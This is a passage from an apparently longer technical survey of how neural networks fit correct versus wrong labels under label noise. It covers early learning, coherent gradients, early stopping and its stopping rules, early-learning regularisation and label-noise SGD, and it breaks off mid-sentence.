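Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur in a simple model. The inputs form two clusters in $d$ dimensions, centred at $v$ and $-v$, where $v$ has length 1. Each input is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension. With probability $\Delta$, a label drawn at random from the two classes replaces the true one, so a fraction $\Delta/2$ of labels is wrong. The example with 70% of labels correct corresponds to $\Delta = 0.6$, and in general the initial push is $1-\Delta$ times what it would be if all labels were correct. A linear classifier, with no hidden layers, learns from these labels by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

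Theorem 1 requires $\sigma$ to be small enough for the given $\Delta$ and the ratio $d/n$ to lie between $1-\Delta/2$ and 1. As $n$ and $d$ grow, the following then holds with probability approaching 1:

- For an initial stretch of training, each step is well aligned with $v$, the direction that separates the true classes. In the proof, the cosine of the angle between them is at least 1/6, whereas a random direction in a high-dimensional space would have a cosine near 0.
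- By the end of that stretch, the classifier predicts the true class for more than 99.99% of the mislabelled examples, up from about 50% at the start.
- Meanwhile the $p - y$ terms shrink for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every noisy label.

Memorisation is possible because there are nearly as many dimensions as examples. Some flat boundary then almost certainly separates the points according to their noisy labels, and gradient descent eventually finds one.

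The theorem shows that early learning requires neither depth nor convolution, though both may strengthen it. Its scope is narrow, because it covers only two classes and a kind of noise under which wrong labels can never be the majority. For convenience, the formal proof assumes $\Delta \leq 1/2$, which means at most 25% of labels are wrong, but Liu and colleagues note that it extends to any $\Delta$ bounded away from 1.

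Suppose there are ten classes and 80% of labels are corrupted under the all-class convention, which replaces each corrupted label with one drawn uniformly from all ten classes. The true class then has 28% of the labels and every other class has 8%. If the network initially gives each class a probability of 0.10, the average push on the true class's score is $0.28 - 0.10 = 0.18$, compared with 0.90 for clean labels. The average push on each wrong class's score is $0.08 - 0.10 = -0.02$, compared with −0.10. Both are one fifth of their clean values, in line with Rolnick and colleagues' noisy loss.

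That loss also implies that when most labels are wrong, early learning can't make the network confident, but it can still rank the true class first. Li and colleagues' best-epoch accuracies are well above chance even at 90% corruption, which shows that early learning still occurs, but in a weaker form.

### Smooth functions first

Another account starts from the function that the network computes. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs) favour low-frequency functions, meaning ones that vary slowly across the input space. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a precise definition. Write the difference between the current function $f_t$ and the function $f^*$ that training approaches as a sum of components $\phi_i$, ordered from low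 to high frequency:

$$f_t - f^* = \sum_i a_i(t)\,\phi_i.$$

Spectral bias means that $a_i(t)$ shrinks faster for lower frequencies. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), networks learn lower frequencies first, whatever their amplitudes.

An isolated wrong label requires a sharp change in the function the network learns. To fit one dog labelled "ship" among many correctly labelled dogs, the function has to switch to "ship" near that image and back a short distance away, whereas the correct labels of similar images need no such switch. The rise in critical images that Arpit and colleagues measured fits this account, although closeness to a decision boundary is not the same as frequency.

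For linear models with squared loss, the tendency to fit correct labels first follows from gradient descent. With learning rate $\eta$, the error along component $i$ after $t$ steps is $(1-\eta\mu_i)^t$ times its initial value, where $\mu_i$ measures how strongly that component is present across the training inputs. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 50 steps, 0.5% of the error remains when $\mu_i = 1$, but 95% remains when $\mu_i = 0.01$. True classes tend to lie along components with large $\mu_i$, which many examples share. Random label errors spread over all the components, so most of the noise takes much longer to fit.

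In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) doubt that a preference for simple functions is a separate cause. They divided ImageNet images into those that a 50-layer residual network reliably learns early and those it learns late. If training starts with a simple boundary and refines it, they argue, the late examples should lie near the final boundary, so a network trained on them should also classify the early ones well. That network classified only 17% of new early-type images correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on early examples. This is good evidence against the idea that training gradually refines a single boundary. It is weaker evidence against spectral bias, which concerns how quickly a function varies and doesn't imply that late examples are enough to locate the boundary.

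### Gradients that agree across examples

Chatterjee and Zielinski's explanation is the coherent gradients hypothesis, which Chatterjee (2020) introduced in *Coherent Gradients*. Each training step follows the average of the examples' gradients. That average is strong in directions that many examples' gradients share and weak in directions that appear in only one, so the weights change mostly in ways that help many examples.

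Chatterjee and Zielinski measure agreement by

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,g_z \cdot g_{z'}]}{\mathbb{E}[\,g_z \cdot g_z]},$$

where $g_z$ and $g_{z'}$ are the gradients of two independently drawn examples. Multiplied by the sample size, coherence indicates how many examples, itself included, a typical example helps when the network takes a step. Their smallest illustration has four examples, each with one feature of its own and one that all four share. The average gradient is four times as strong on the shared feature as on any individual one. Coherence is 5/8, so each example helps 2.5 examples.

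In a sample of 50,000 ImageNet images, each image's gradient helped the network fit about 40 images at the peak, compared with fewer than five when random pixels replaced the images. Chatterjee and Zielinski also trained the network with random labels on half the images. The correctly labelled images had more coherent gradients, and the network learned them much faster.

In Chatterjee's MNIST experiments, a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units learned from data in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples had randomly permuted labels. Whenever only some of the examples were permuted, the network fitted correct labels faster than wrong ones, even at 75%, where about two thirds of the labels were wrong. At 25% and 50%, the correctly labelled examples together also produced most of the initial fall in the loss. At 75%, the mislabelled examples together contributed more from the start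 because there were more of them. Each correctly labelled example still appeared to contribute more on average over the first ten steps, but Chatterjee describes the statistical evidence for this as not overwhelming.

An experiment gives stronger support to the gradient account. For each weight, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme per-example gradients in every batch of 100, which weakens directions that only a few examples support. With at least two values clipped at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels. The network could still learn the common pattern but could no longer memorise many exceptions. No comparable experiment removes the cause proposed by the spectral account and checks whether the effect disappears.

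Coherence is still an imperfect guide to what a network is learning. Even when AlexNet was trained on random pixels, its coherence peaked at 40 examples helped. The first layer fitted each image separately, while the later layers had similar gradients for all of them. Coherence can also be high on any dataset in the first few steps, because all the examples push a poorly initialised network towards more reasonable outputs. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's own conclusion that the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "is complicated".

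### A task where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in modular arithmetic. Their main task is to compute $(a+b) \bmod 113$, the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs form the training set. The network has one hidden layer and receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 is close to 6. Wrong labels follow the wrong-class convention. Each training step uses the whole training set (full-batch training).

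The networks fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones. This happened with several optimisers, whether or not the network was large enough to fit every label. The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Much later in training, many of these networks also learned the arithmetic rule (discussed in a later section).

To explain the order, Liu and Lu compare how much one step reduces the loss per example in each group. Let $g_c$ and $g_w$ be the summed gradients of the $n_c$ correctly labelled and $n_w$ mislabelled examples. For a small step, the reductions are proportional to

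$$s_c = \frac{g_c \cdot (g_c + g_w)}{n_c}, \qquad s_w = \frac{g_w \cdot (g_c + g_w)}{n_w}.$$

They found that, at the start of training, $g_c \cdot g_w$ was negative, so the correctly labelled and mislabelled groups partly opposed each other, but $s_c$ and $s_w$ were both positive. They argue that $s_w$ can be larger than $s_c$ because the mislabelled group is small, which gives each of its members a stronger push. Chatterjee used the same per-example measure on MNIST, where it favoured correct labels.

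Group size can't be the whole reason. A smaller $n_w$ shrinks the denominator, but $g_w$ then sums fewer gradients too. The negative term $g_c \cdot g_w$ is also divided among fewer mislabelled examples, so it lowers $s_w$ more. For $s_w$ to be larger, correctly labelled examples must reinforce one another unusually little.

Modular addition would produce this because two different sums that share one number, such as 3 + 5 and 3 + 9, never have the same correct answer. Early in training, the network gives similar outputs for both because they share the 3. Raising the score of 8 for the first sum also raises it for the second, where 8 is wrong, so fitting one correct label makes the other harder to fit. If 3 + 5 is instead mislabelled as 12, its label matches the correct answer to 3 + 9. Training on 3 + 9 then helps the network fit the wrong label, which partly offsets the interference from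 other sums containing a 3. On average, this makes wrong labels easier to fit than correct ones. The advantage should shrink as more of the sums that share a number are mislabelled, which matches the larger gap at low corruption rates.

Liu and Lu report a similar reversal on MNIST with a three-layer network. After one epoch, which is a single step in their full-batch training, the network's predictions matched a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones. But this can happen without any memorisation. At 5% corruption, the network predicted the correct digit for only 2.86% of correctly labelled images, far below chance. If it did equally badly on the mislabelled images, it predicted a wrong digit for about 97% of them. A label drawn at random from the nine wrong digits would match such a prediction one time in nine, so the network would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels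 overall.

| Corruption rate | Epoch | Correct labels matched | Wrong labels matched | Wrong labels expected to match without memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

The observed values are close to the expected ones in all four cases, so the MNIST check gives no real evidence that the network fitted wrong labels first. Accidental matches do not explain the modular arithmetic result, because with 112 possible wrong answers they could account for at most about 0.9% of the wrong labels.

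### What decides the order

Liu and Lu suggest that the reversal depends on full-batch training, because small batches contain different mislabelled examples each time and so do not repeatedly push the network towards the same wrong labels. Batch size may affect how strong the effect is, but full-batch training does not reverse the order by itself, since the linear classifier in Theorem 1 also uses the full gradient at every step and still fits correct labels first.

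*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network, again with full-batch training. Each input has two parts, a signal $\mu$ whose sign gives the true class and $d$-dimensional random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each example. During training, the network's weights grow along the shared signal and along each example's own noise. Both kinds of growth support the listed label when it is correct, but when it is wrong, only growth along the example's noise supports it, while growth along the signal supports the true class. The network therefore predicts the true class for every training example as long as the signal part is larger.

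The update equations show which part grows faster. Every example contributes to the signal, but mislabelled ones subtract from it, whereas only one example contributes to growth along its own noise. With a fraction $\tau$ of labels flipped in each class, the initial growth rates have a ratio of roughly

$$(1-2\tau)\,\frac{n\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2 d}.$$

The network fits correct labels first when this ratio is well above 1. In a simulation with 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions, a signal of length 20, $\sigma = 1$ and 10% of labels flipped, the ratio is 16. The network's accuracy on the wrong labels first fell to zero and then rose, as the theorem predicts. A standard convolutional network, trained in small batches on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% flipped labels, showed the same pattern. In the simulation, flipping 45% of the labels would reduce the ratio to 2, and flipping 49% would reduce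 it to 0.4. At 49%, individual noise would grow faster than the signal, although most labels would still be correct.

Whether a network fits correct labels first therefore depends on more than the share of labels that are correct. There must also be enough examples, and the features that identify a class must be strong compared with those that identify a single example. Images of the same digit share many pixels, so even an untrained network responds to them in similar ways. In modular addition, $a + b \bmod p$, pairs with the same answer have almost no such similarity at first. Knowing $a$ alone reveals nothing about the answer, and a network that treats every number as an unrelated symbol has no basis at first for grouping those pairs.

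Gradients from wrong labels can also share a direction. The theorem for the convolutional network covers only random flips, and the cancellation argument assumes that errors do not depend on the input. When Drory and colleagues gave every image in a cluster the same wrong label, the labels within that cluster were as consistent as correct ones would have been. The gradients from such a cluster reinforce each other from the first step, so a network can learn the error as early as it learns the true classes elsewhere.

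## Early stopping and distance from initialisation

If a network fits correct labels before wrong ones, halting training at the right moment, known as early stopping, keeps most of what it has learned and avoids most of the memorisation. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs, the window for stopping was short but clear. After five epochs, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training images when 20% of labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. Memorisation set in around epochs 10 to 12 at every corruption rate from 20% to 80%. Accuracy on clean test data peaked on average between the fifth and sixth epochs at 20% corruption, and around the third at 80%.

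The same window can be described by how far the weights have moved from their starting values. In a simple model, the weights need to move only a short distance to learn the true classes, but a long way to fit the wrong labels.

### A theorem for clustered data

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) considers $n$ training inputs that form $m$ clusters of similar size. Every input is a unit vector within a distance $\varepsilon_0$ of its cluster's centre. All inputs in a cluster have the same true class, though a class may have several clusters. Classes are numbers between −1 and 1, at least $\delta$ apart. In each cluster, up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels may be wrong, in any pattern.

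The network has one hidden layer and a single output, $f(W,x) = v^{T}\phi(Wx)$, with a smooth activation function $\phi$. Gradient descent on the squared error trains only the hidden weights $W$, which start at random values $W_0$.

The proof uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix with one row per training example. Each row lists the derivatives of the network's output for that example with respect to all the weights. If $r_t$ is the vector of errors after $t$ steps (outputs minus listed labels), a small step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

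$$r_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta J J^{T})\, r_t.$$

As in a linear model, each step multiplies the error along each direction by a fixed factor, $1-\eta\sigma^2$, where the singular value $\sigma$ measures how strongly the weights can affect the outputs in that direction. A direction with a singular value ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many steps to fit.

Suppose first that all inputs in a cluster are identical. The Jacobian then has at most $m$ different rows, so its rank is at most $m$. The network gives every member of a cluster the same output, so gradient descent fits each cluster to the average of its labels. If a fraction $\rho$ of those labels is wrong, each by at most 2, the average is within $2\rho$ of the true label. The theorem for this case guarantees an error of at most $4\rho$. The nearest class is the true one if the error is below $\delta/2$, which gives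 the condition $\rho \leq \delta/8$. Such a network never memorises its wrong labels, however long it trains, so early stopping is unnecessary.

When clusters have some width, the Jacobian has a few large singular values and many small ones. The true labels lie mostly along the directions with large singular values, and the label errors mostly along those with small ones. The main theorem requires narrow clusters, enough hidden units and again $\rho \leq \delta/8$. With high probability, the network then predicts the true class for every input within $\varepsilon_0$ of a cluster centre, including every mislabelled training example, after at most on the order of $m$ steps (for well-separated centres). The required number of hidden units depends on the clusters but not on $n$.

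Up to that point, the weights have moved a distance of at most order $\sqrt{m/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ measures how easily the network can tell the cluster centres apart. This bound does not depend on the number of wrong labels. Fitting those labels takes much more movement, because the network must turn an input difference of about $\varepsilon_0$ into an output difference of at least $\delta$. If the starting weights are not too large, the distance needed is at least of order

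$$\lVert W - W_0\rVert \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\rho n}{m}}\;\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

Four times as many wrong labels double this bound, and so does halving the width of the clusters.

Two experiments support this picture. For a 20-layer residual network and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values of the Jacobian exceeded a tenth of the largest, both before and after training. On 3,000 MNIST images, the weights moved further from initialisation when more labels were corrupted. Although the bound implies that memorisation requires the weights to move far, a harder task may also require this with clean labels, so distance alone does not establish memorisation.

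### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover heavy corruption. For two classes at −1 and +1, $\delta$ is 2 and the theorem applies only when at most 25% of labels are wrong. For ten equally spaced classes, $\delta$ is 2/9 and the limit is 2.8%.

Part of the problem is that the classes are points on a line, so wrong labels can pull a cluster's average towards a different class. Image classifiers normally have one output per class. With that setup, if the inputs in a cluster were identical, each output would settle at that class's share of the cluster's labels, and the true class would have the largest output whenever it was the most common label. This would extend the argument to symmetric noise with most labels wrong, but Li and colleagues do not prove this, and clusters whose inputs differ would need a separate proof.

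Their MNIST experiment goes well beyond the theorem. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on 50,000 images, some with labels drawn uniformly at random. When half the labels were redrawn at random, about 45% of all labels would be wrong if the draw included the true class. At this level of corruption, the early-stopped network predicted the true labels of nearly all the training images. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted almost all the corrupted labels, and its accuracy on the true labels had dropped.

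Most labels in that experiment are still correct, so the 83% that Baygorrea and Gomes measured with 80% of labels wrong is better evidence for heavy corruption, although MNIST is an easy dataset. The DivideMix paper's figures show that early stopping still helps on CIFAR-10 at 80% corruption, but it recovers much less accuracy.

### Raw labels from the web

Early stopping has also worked with labels that nobody had checked. Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, searched Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes and used each search term as the label. This gave them 1.45 million images, compared with 130,000 in the original training set for those classes. Between 10% and 50% of the labels were correct, depending on the class. A 50-layer residual network, stopped after about 60 epochs, had a test error of 10.56%, while the same architecture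 trained on the original clean images had 15%.

For CIFAR-10, they took 426,500 images from Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and about half of the labels were wrong. An 18-layer residual network trained on these images reached 92.15% accuracy on a newer test set, compared with 85.2% after training on the clean CIFAR-10 images. At its best epoch, around the thirtieth, its predictions matched nearly all the labels in a subset known to be clean but only about 65% of the labels overall.

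These comparisons do not isolate the effect of early stopping, because the raw datasets also contain more correct labels. About half of the 426,500 raw labels are correct, which is over 200,000, or about four times as many as in the clean CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy fell when Yilmaz and Heckel replaced clean images with an equal number of raw ones, but rose when they added ten raw images for each clean one they removed. This agrees with Rolnick and colleagues' finding that plenty of correct labels can make up for a high proportion of wrong ones. The CIFAR-10 accuracies also come from the epoch that scored best on the test set.

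Many of the raw errors were fairly harmless. A search for "tomcat", one of the terms for cats, returned fighter jets and images related to server software. With the training set cut to 50,000 images and about 45% of labels wrong, overfitting did much less damage with raw labels than with random flips. But early stopping cannot correct patterned errors, such as those between related classes. When Yilmaz and Heckel added 35 classes, some of which overlapped with others, the early-stopped network did worse overall than one trained on clean images. It confused ice lollies with ice cream, for example, because the searches for the two returned similar pictures.

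### When stopping early brings no gain

Stopping early is not always better than training to the end. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars' labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy only after fitting every random label, and lost little accuracy with further training. The same happened when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

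Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then analysed a kernel method, which predicts labels from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. There are two classes, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random. The kernel has a linear part of strength $\mu_1$, which learns the true rule, and a remainder of strength $\mu_\star$, which lets it fit individual labels. With no explicit regularisation, early stopping improves test accuracy exactly when

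$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

The threshold is 0.83 when 20% of labels are random and 0.16 when 80% are random, which with two classes means that only 40% are wrong. Training with a kernel whose ratio is 0.5 should therefore run to the end in the first case and stop early in the second. In this model, heavier corruption makes early stopping useful for more kernels.

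No such formula exists for deep networks, and the main experiment used only 20% random labels. But the DivideMix results on CIFAR-10 show the same tendency. The gain from stopping at the best epoch grew from about 4 percentage points at 20% corruption to 37 at 80%.

### Choosing the stopping time

In practice, the stopping time has to be chosen using the available data. If a small clean subset of the training data is available, Yilmaz and Heckel suggest stopping once the network fits nearly all of it. Without clean labels, the simplest option is to hold out some of the noisy data and stop when accuracy on the held-out labels peaks. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the test accuracy at this epoch alongside the best and final test accuracies, to measure how much accuracy this choice loses.

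Symmetric noise preserves the ranking of classifiers, so clean accuracy and expected noisy accuracy should peak at the same epoch. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument for average precision on satellite images with incomplete labels. However, sampling error makes the best epoch hard to identify. With ten classes and 80% of labels changed to a different class, differences in accuracy become nine times smaller, so a gap of 5 percentage points between two epochs shrinks to about 0.6. Noisy accuracy measured on 500 examples has a standard error of about 1.7 points, although some of this error cancels when the same examples are used at every epoch. A larger validation set reduces the error but leaves fewer examples for training.

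Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid held-out data altogether. Their method, Label Wave, counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch:

$$PC_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,t-1}\big].$$

This number falls while the network learns the general pattern, then rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them also changes its predictions for other examples. Label Wave smooths the count over several epochs and selects the network as it was at the first minimum of the smoothed count.

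At symmetric corruption rates from 20% to 80%, Label Wave came within one percentage point of the best epoch's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 40% corruption, it reached 81.6%, compared with 80.3% when 5% of the data was held out for noisy validation and 77.4% when 30% was. It was just as close under instance-dependent noise, but at an 80% rate the best epoch had only 20.6% accuracy, so even a perfect stopping rule would have been of little use.

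Baygorrea and Gomes tested another signal, the statistical complexity of the network's predictions. For class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, it is the product

$$C(p) = \left(-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\sum_k \Big(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2\right).$$

Complexity is the product of uncertainty and distance from equal probabilities, so it is zero for both a uniform guess and complete certainty. With ten classes, it is highest when the largest probability is about 0.76. The rule stops training when the average complexity over the training set peaks.

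The table shows how many percentage points of clean test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch on MNIST, under the wrong-class convention.

| Stopping rule | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch (200) | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Peak complexity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 examples | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 examples | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
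| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, three-epoch average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Up to 40% corruption, stopping at peak complexity worked about as well as the established rules. At 60% and above, the peak came far too late, well after memorisation had begun. On average it came at epoch 20 with 60% of labels wrong and at epoch 32 with 80%. This is probably because complexity depends on confidence. When 80% of labels are wrong, a network that has learned only the general pattern should give the true class a probability of about 0.2. It has to memorise labels to become confident enough for complexity to peak. In these runs, average confidence at the peak was about 0.6.

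The established rules also performed well on Fashion-MNIST, with other training settings, and when each wrong label was the next class. In each of these conditions, unsmoothed Label Wave and noisy validation with 1,000 examples lost an average of 0.3 to 2.0 points across corruption rates. However, all the networks had the same small, fully connected architecture, and Baygorrea and Gomes used clean labels to identify the best Label Wave settings.

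### Holding on to the early solution

Early stopping also ends learning from correct labels that the network has not yet fitted. Liu and colleagues developed early-learning regularisation (ELR) so that training can continue without memorisation. For each training example $i$, ELR keeps a target $t_i$, a running average of the network's own class probabilities $p_i$:

$$t_i \leftarrow \beta\, t_i + (1-\beta)\, p_i, \qquad 0 \leq \beta < 1.$$

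It then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ that rewards agreement between the current prediction and this target:

$$L_{\mathrm{ELR}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 - p_i \cdot t_i\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. In the gradient, the usual term $p_i - y_i$ becomes $p_i - y_i + \lambda g_i$. Leaving out the index $i$, the entry of $g_i$ for class $c$ is

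$$g_c = \frac{p_c}{1 - p\cdot t}\sum_{k}(t_k - t_c)\,p_k.$$

If the target favours the true class, $g_c$ is negative for that class, so gradient descent raises its score whatever the listed label.

If the network and its targets both give the true class a probability of 0.9 in the earlier example of two classes with 70% of labels correct, then $p \cdot t = 0.82$ and $g_c = -0.4$ for the true class. With $\lambda = 2$, chosen for illustration, the gradient changes from −0.1 to −0.9 for a correctly labelled example and from 0.9 to 0.1 for a mislabelled one. The total push from correct labels rises from 0.07 to 0.63, while the push from wrong labels falls from 0.27 to 0.03, so correct labels continue to dominate training.

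The added term does not use the labels, so it also reinforces wrong early predictions. ELR therefore depends on how accurate the network is before memorisation begins, and that accuracy falls as corruption increases.

On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer residual network, ELR still gave large gains at high corruption rates. At 60% symmetric corruption, its accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary cross-entropy training. At 80%, ELR reached 73.9% and cross-entropy 53.8%. On CIFAR-100, also at 80%, ELR reached 29.8% and cross-entropy 18.1%.

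A stronger version, ELR+, computes targets from a running average of the network's weights, trains two networks that supply each other's targets, and uses mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, ELR+ reached 91.1% accuracy at 80% corruption and 75.2% at 90%. Ordinary training reached 62.9% and 42.7% even at its best epoch. Much of this improvement came from the three additions. In a separate test at 80% corruption, accuracy was 72.5% without any of them and 88.6% with all three.

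The gains were smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping images labelled automatically from the surrounding text, with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, cross-entropy training reached 69.1% accuracy, ELR 72.9% and ELR+ 74.8%. If the label errors follow patterns that the network learns early, they also enter ELR's targets.

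## The noise in stochastic gradient descent as a regulariser

Stochastic gradient descent may regularise without the explicit loss term that early-learning regularisation adds, because the noise from its random batches makes some solutions harder to settle in than others. Theoretical work shows that random changes to the labels can strengthen this effect, but most of this work concerns labels that change at every step, which affect training very differently from wrong labels fixed in the dataset.

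### Two things called label noise

Suppose a corrupted dataset labels a photograph of a dog "ship". That label stays the same in every epoch, so the network trains on the same error hundreds of times and can memorise it. In label-noise SGD, by contrast, the dataset has the correct label, "dog", and the training procedure changes it at random for a single step. No particular wrong label lasts long enough for the network to memorise it, and "dog" is still the most common label over the course of training.

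*Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise* (2024) analyses label errors that stay fixed during training by splitting the gradient into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones. If 80% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a batch of 8 examples contains 6.4 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The variation between batches is noise, and larger batches reduce its effect. The wrong labels' average contribution to the gradient is the same at any batch size, so fixed errors also change the average direction of the updates.

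### Why noise favours flat solutions

A solution is flat if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. The Hessian $\nabla^2 L$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along different directions, and its trace is their sum.

A model with only two parameters shows how noise can favour flatness. Let the prediction be $ab$, the only training label 1, and the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ fits perfectly, and the trace of the Hessian there is $a^2+b^2$. It is 2 at $a=b=1$ but about 100 at $a=10$, $b=0.1$. If the prediction differs from the label by $e$, a gradient step changes $a$ by $-\eta e b$ and $b$ by $-\eta e a$, so

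$$a^2 - b^2 \;\to\; (1-\eta^2e^2)\,(a^2-b^2).$$

Every step with a nonzero error brings $a^2$ and $b^2$ closer together, towards the flattest solution. With a constant label, the error soon reaches zero and the movement stops. If each step instead adds a fresh $+1$ or $-1$ to the label, the error never stays at zero, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the difference between $a^2$ and $b^2$ halves every 3,500 to 7,000 steps. A fixed wrong label has no such effect, because the model fits it (for example, $ab=2$ if the dataset lists 2 instead of 1) and then stops changing.

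Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version for squared loss. At each step, their algorithm draws a batch of $B$ examples and adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random to each label. Over time it behaves like gradient descent on a regularised loss, $L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\operatorname{tr}\log\!\Big(I - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2 L(\theta)\Big).$$

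Higher learning rates, larger perturbations and smaller batches strengthen the regularisation. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $B = 100$, $\lambda$ is 0.001. For small learning rates, $R$ is close to a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. At larger learning rates, $R$ penalises sharp directions disproportionately. When an eigenvalue reaches 90% of $2/\eta$, its penalty is about 2.6 times what the trace would give.

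The proof follows the small random displacement $\xi$ that the perturbations cause around a solution. Although $\xi$ averages to zero, it adds the second-order term $\tfrac12\nabla^3L(\xi,\xi)$ to the gradient. For small learning rates, this term averages to $\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\nabla\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L$, so gradient descent drifts towards lower curvature.

The regularising effect depends on how the size of the noise varies with direction. Perturbing label $i$ moves the parameters along $\nabla f_i(\theta)$, the direction that changes the network's output for that example fastest. The noise is therefore strongest in sharp directions. Noise of equal size in all directions would move the parameters less in sharp directions than in flat ones, because the loss pulls them back harder there.

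The theorem assumes that training starts near a solution with zero loss, and it guarantees that SGD comes close to a stationary point of the regularised objective within a polynomial number of steps. Zero loss here means a perfect fit to the labels in the dataset, so if some labels are wrong, the theorem describes a search for flatter solutions among those that have memorised the wrong labels.

### Recovering a sparse rule

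HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, give a case in which fresh label noise provably leads to the true rule. The model has one parameter $v_j$ for each of $d$ inputs and predicts

$$f_v(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} v_j^2\,x_j.$$

In the true rule, only $r$ parameters are 1 and the rest are 0. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels in the training set are correct, and there are far fewer examples than parameters, so many wrong rules also fit the training data. Up to logarithmic factors, $r^2$ examples are enough for SGD with added label noise to recover every parameter to any chosen accuracy, with probability at least 0.9. The starting parameters can be arbitrarily large if the label noise is large enough and the learning rate falls in three prescribed stages.

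The noise works because its effect on each parameter is proportional to the parameter itself. A perturbation $s$ multiplies $v_j$ by $1+\eta s x_j$. If one step raises a parameter by 10% and the next lowers it by 10%, the parameter ends at $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$ of its original value. Parameters that the data do not support therefore shrink towards zero, while the gradient of the loss restores those that the true rule depends on.

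Gradient descent without noise lacks this shrinkage. From a large starting point, it finds a solution that fits the training data but has many nonzero parameters. Adding Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction does not fix this. HaoChen and colleagues proved that, when the true parameters are all zero and there are at most $d/3$ examples, the learned parameters never settle into a stable distribution under such noise.

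They also tested a 19-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Adding fresh label noise improved validation performance by around 15%, to the level of small-batch training. Gaussian noise, even at its best setting, improved it by only around 2%. These labels were also correct to begin with, so the experiment supports adding label noise during training but provides little evidence about how well networks tolerate wrong labels.

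### Random flips when the signal is weak

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, study data whose useful signal is weak. Each input has two patches. One contains $y\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector and the class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the other contains random noise unrelated to the class. The noise is therefore in the inputs, and the listed labels are all correct. The signal-to-noise ratio is

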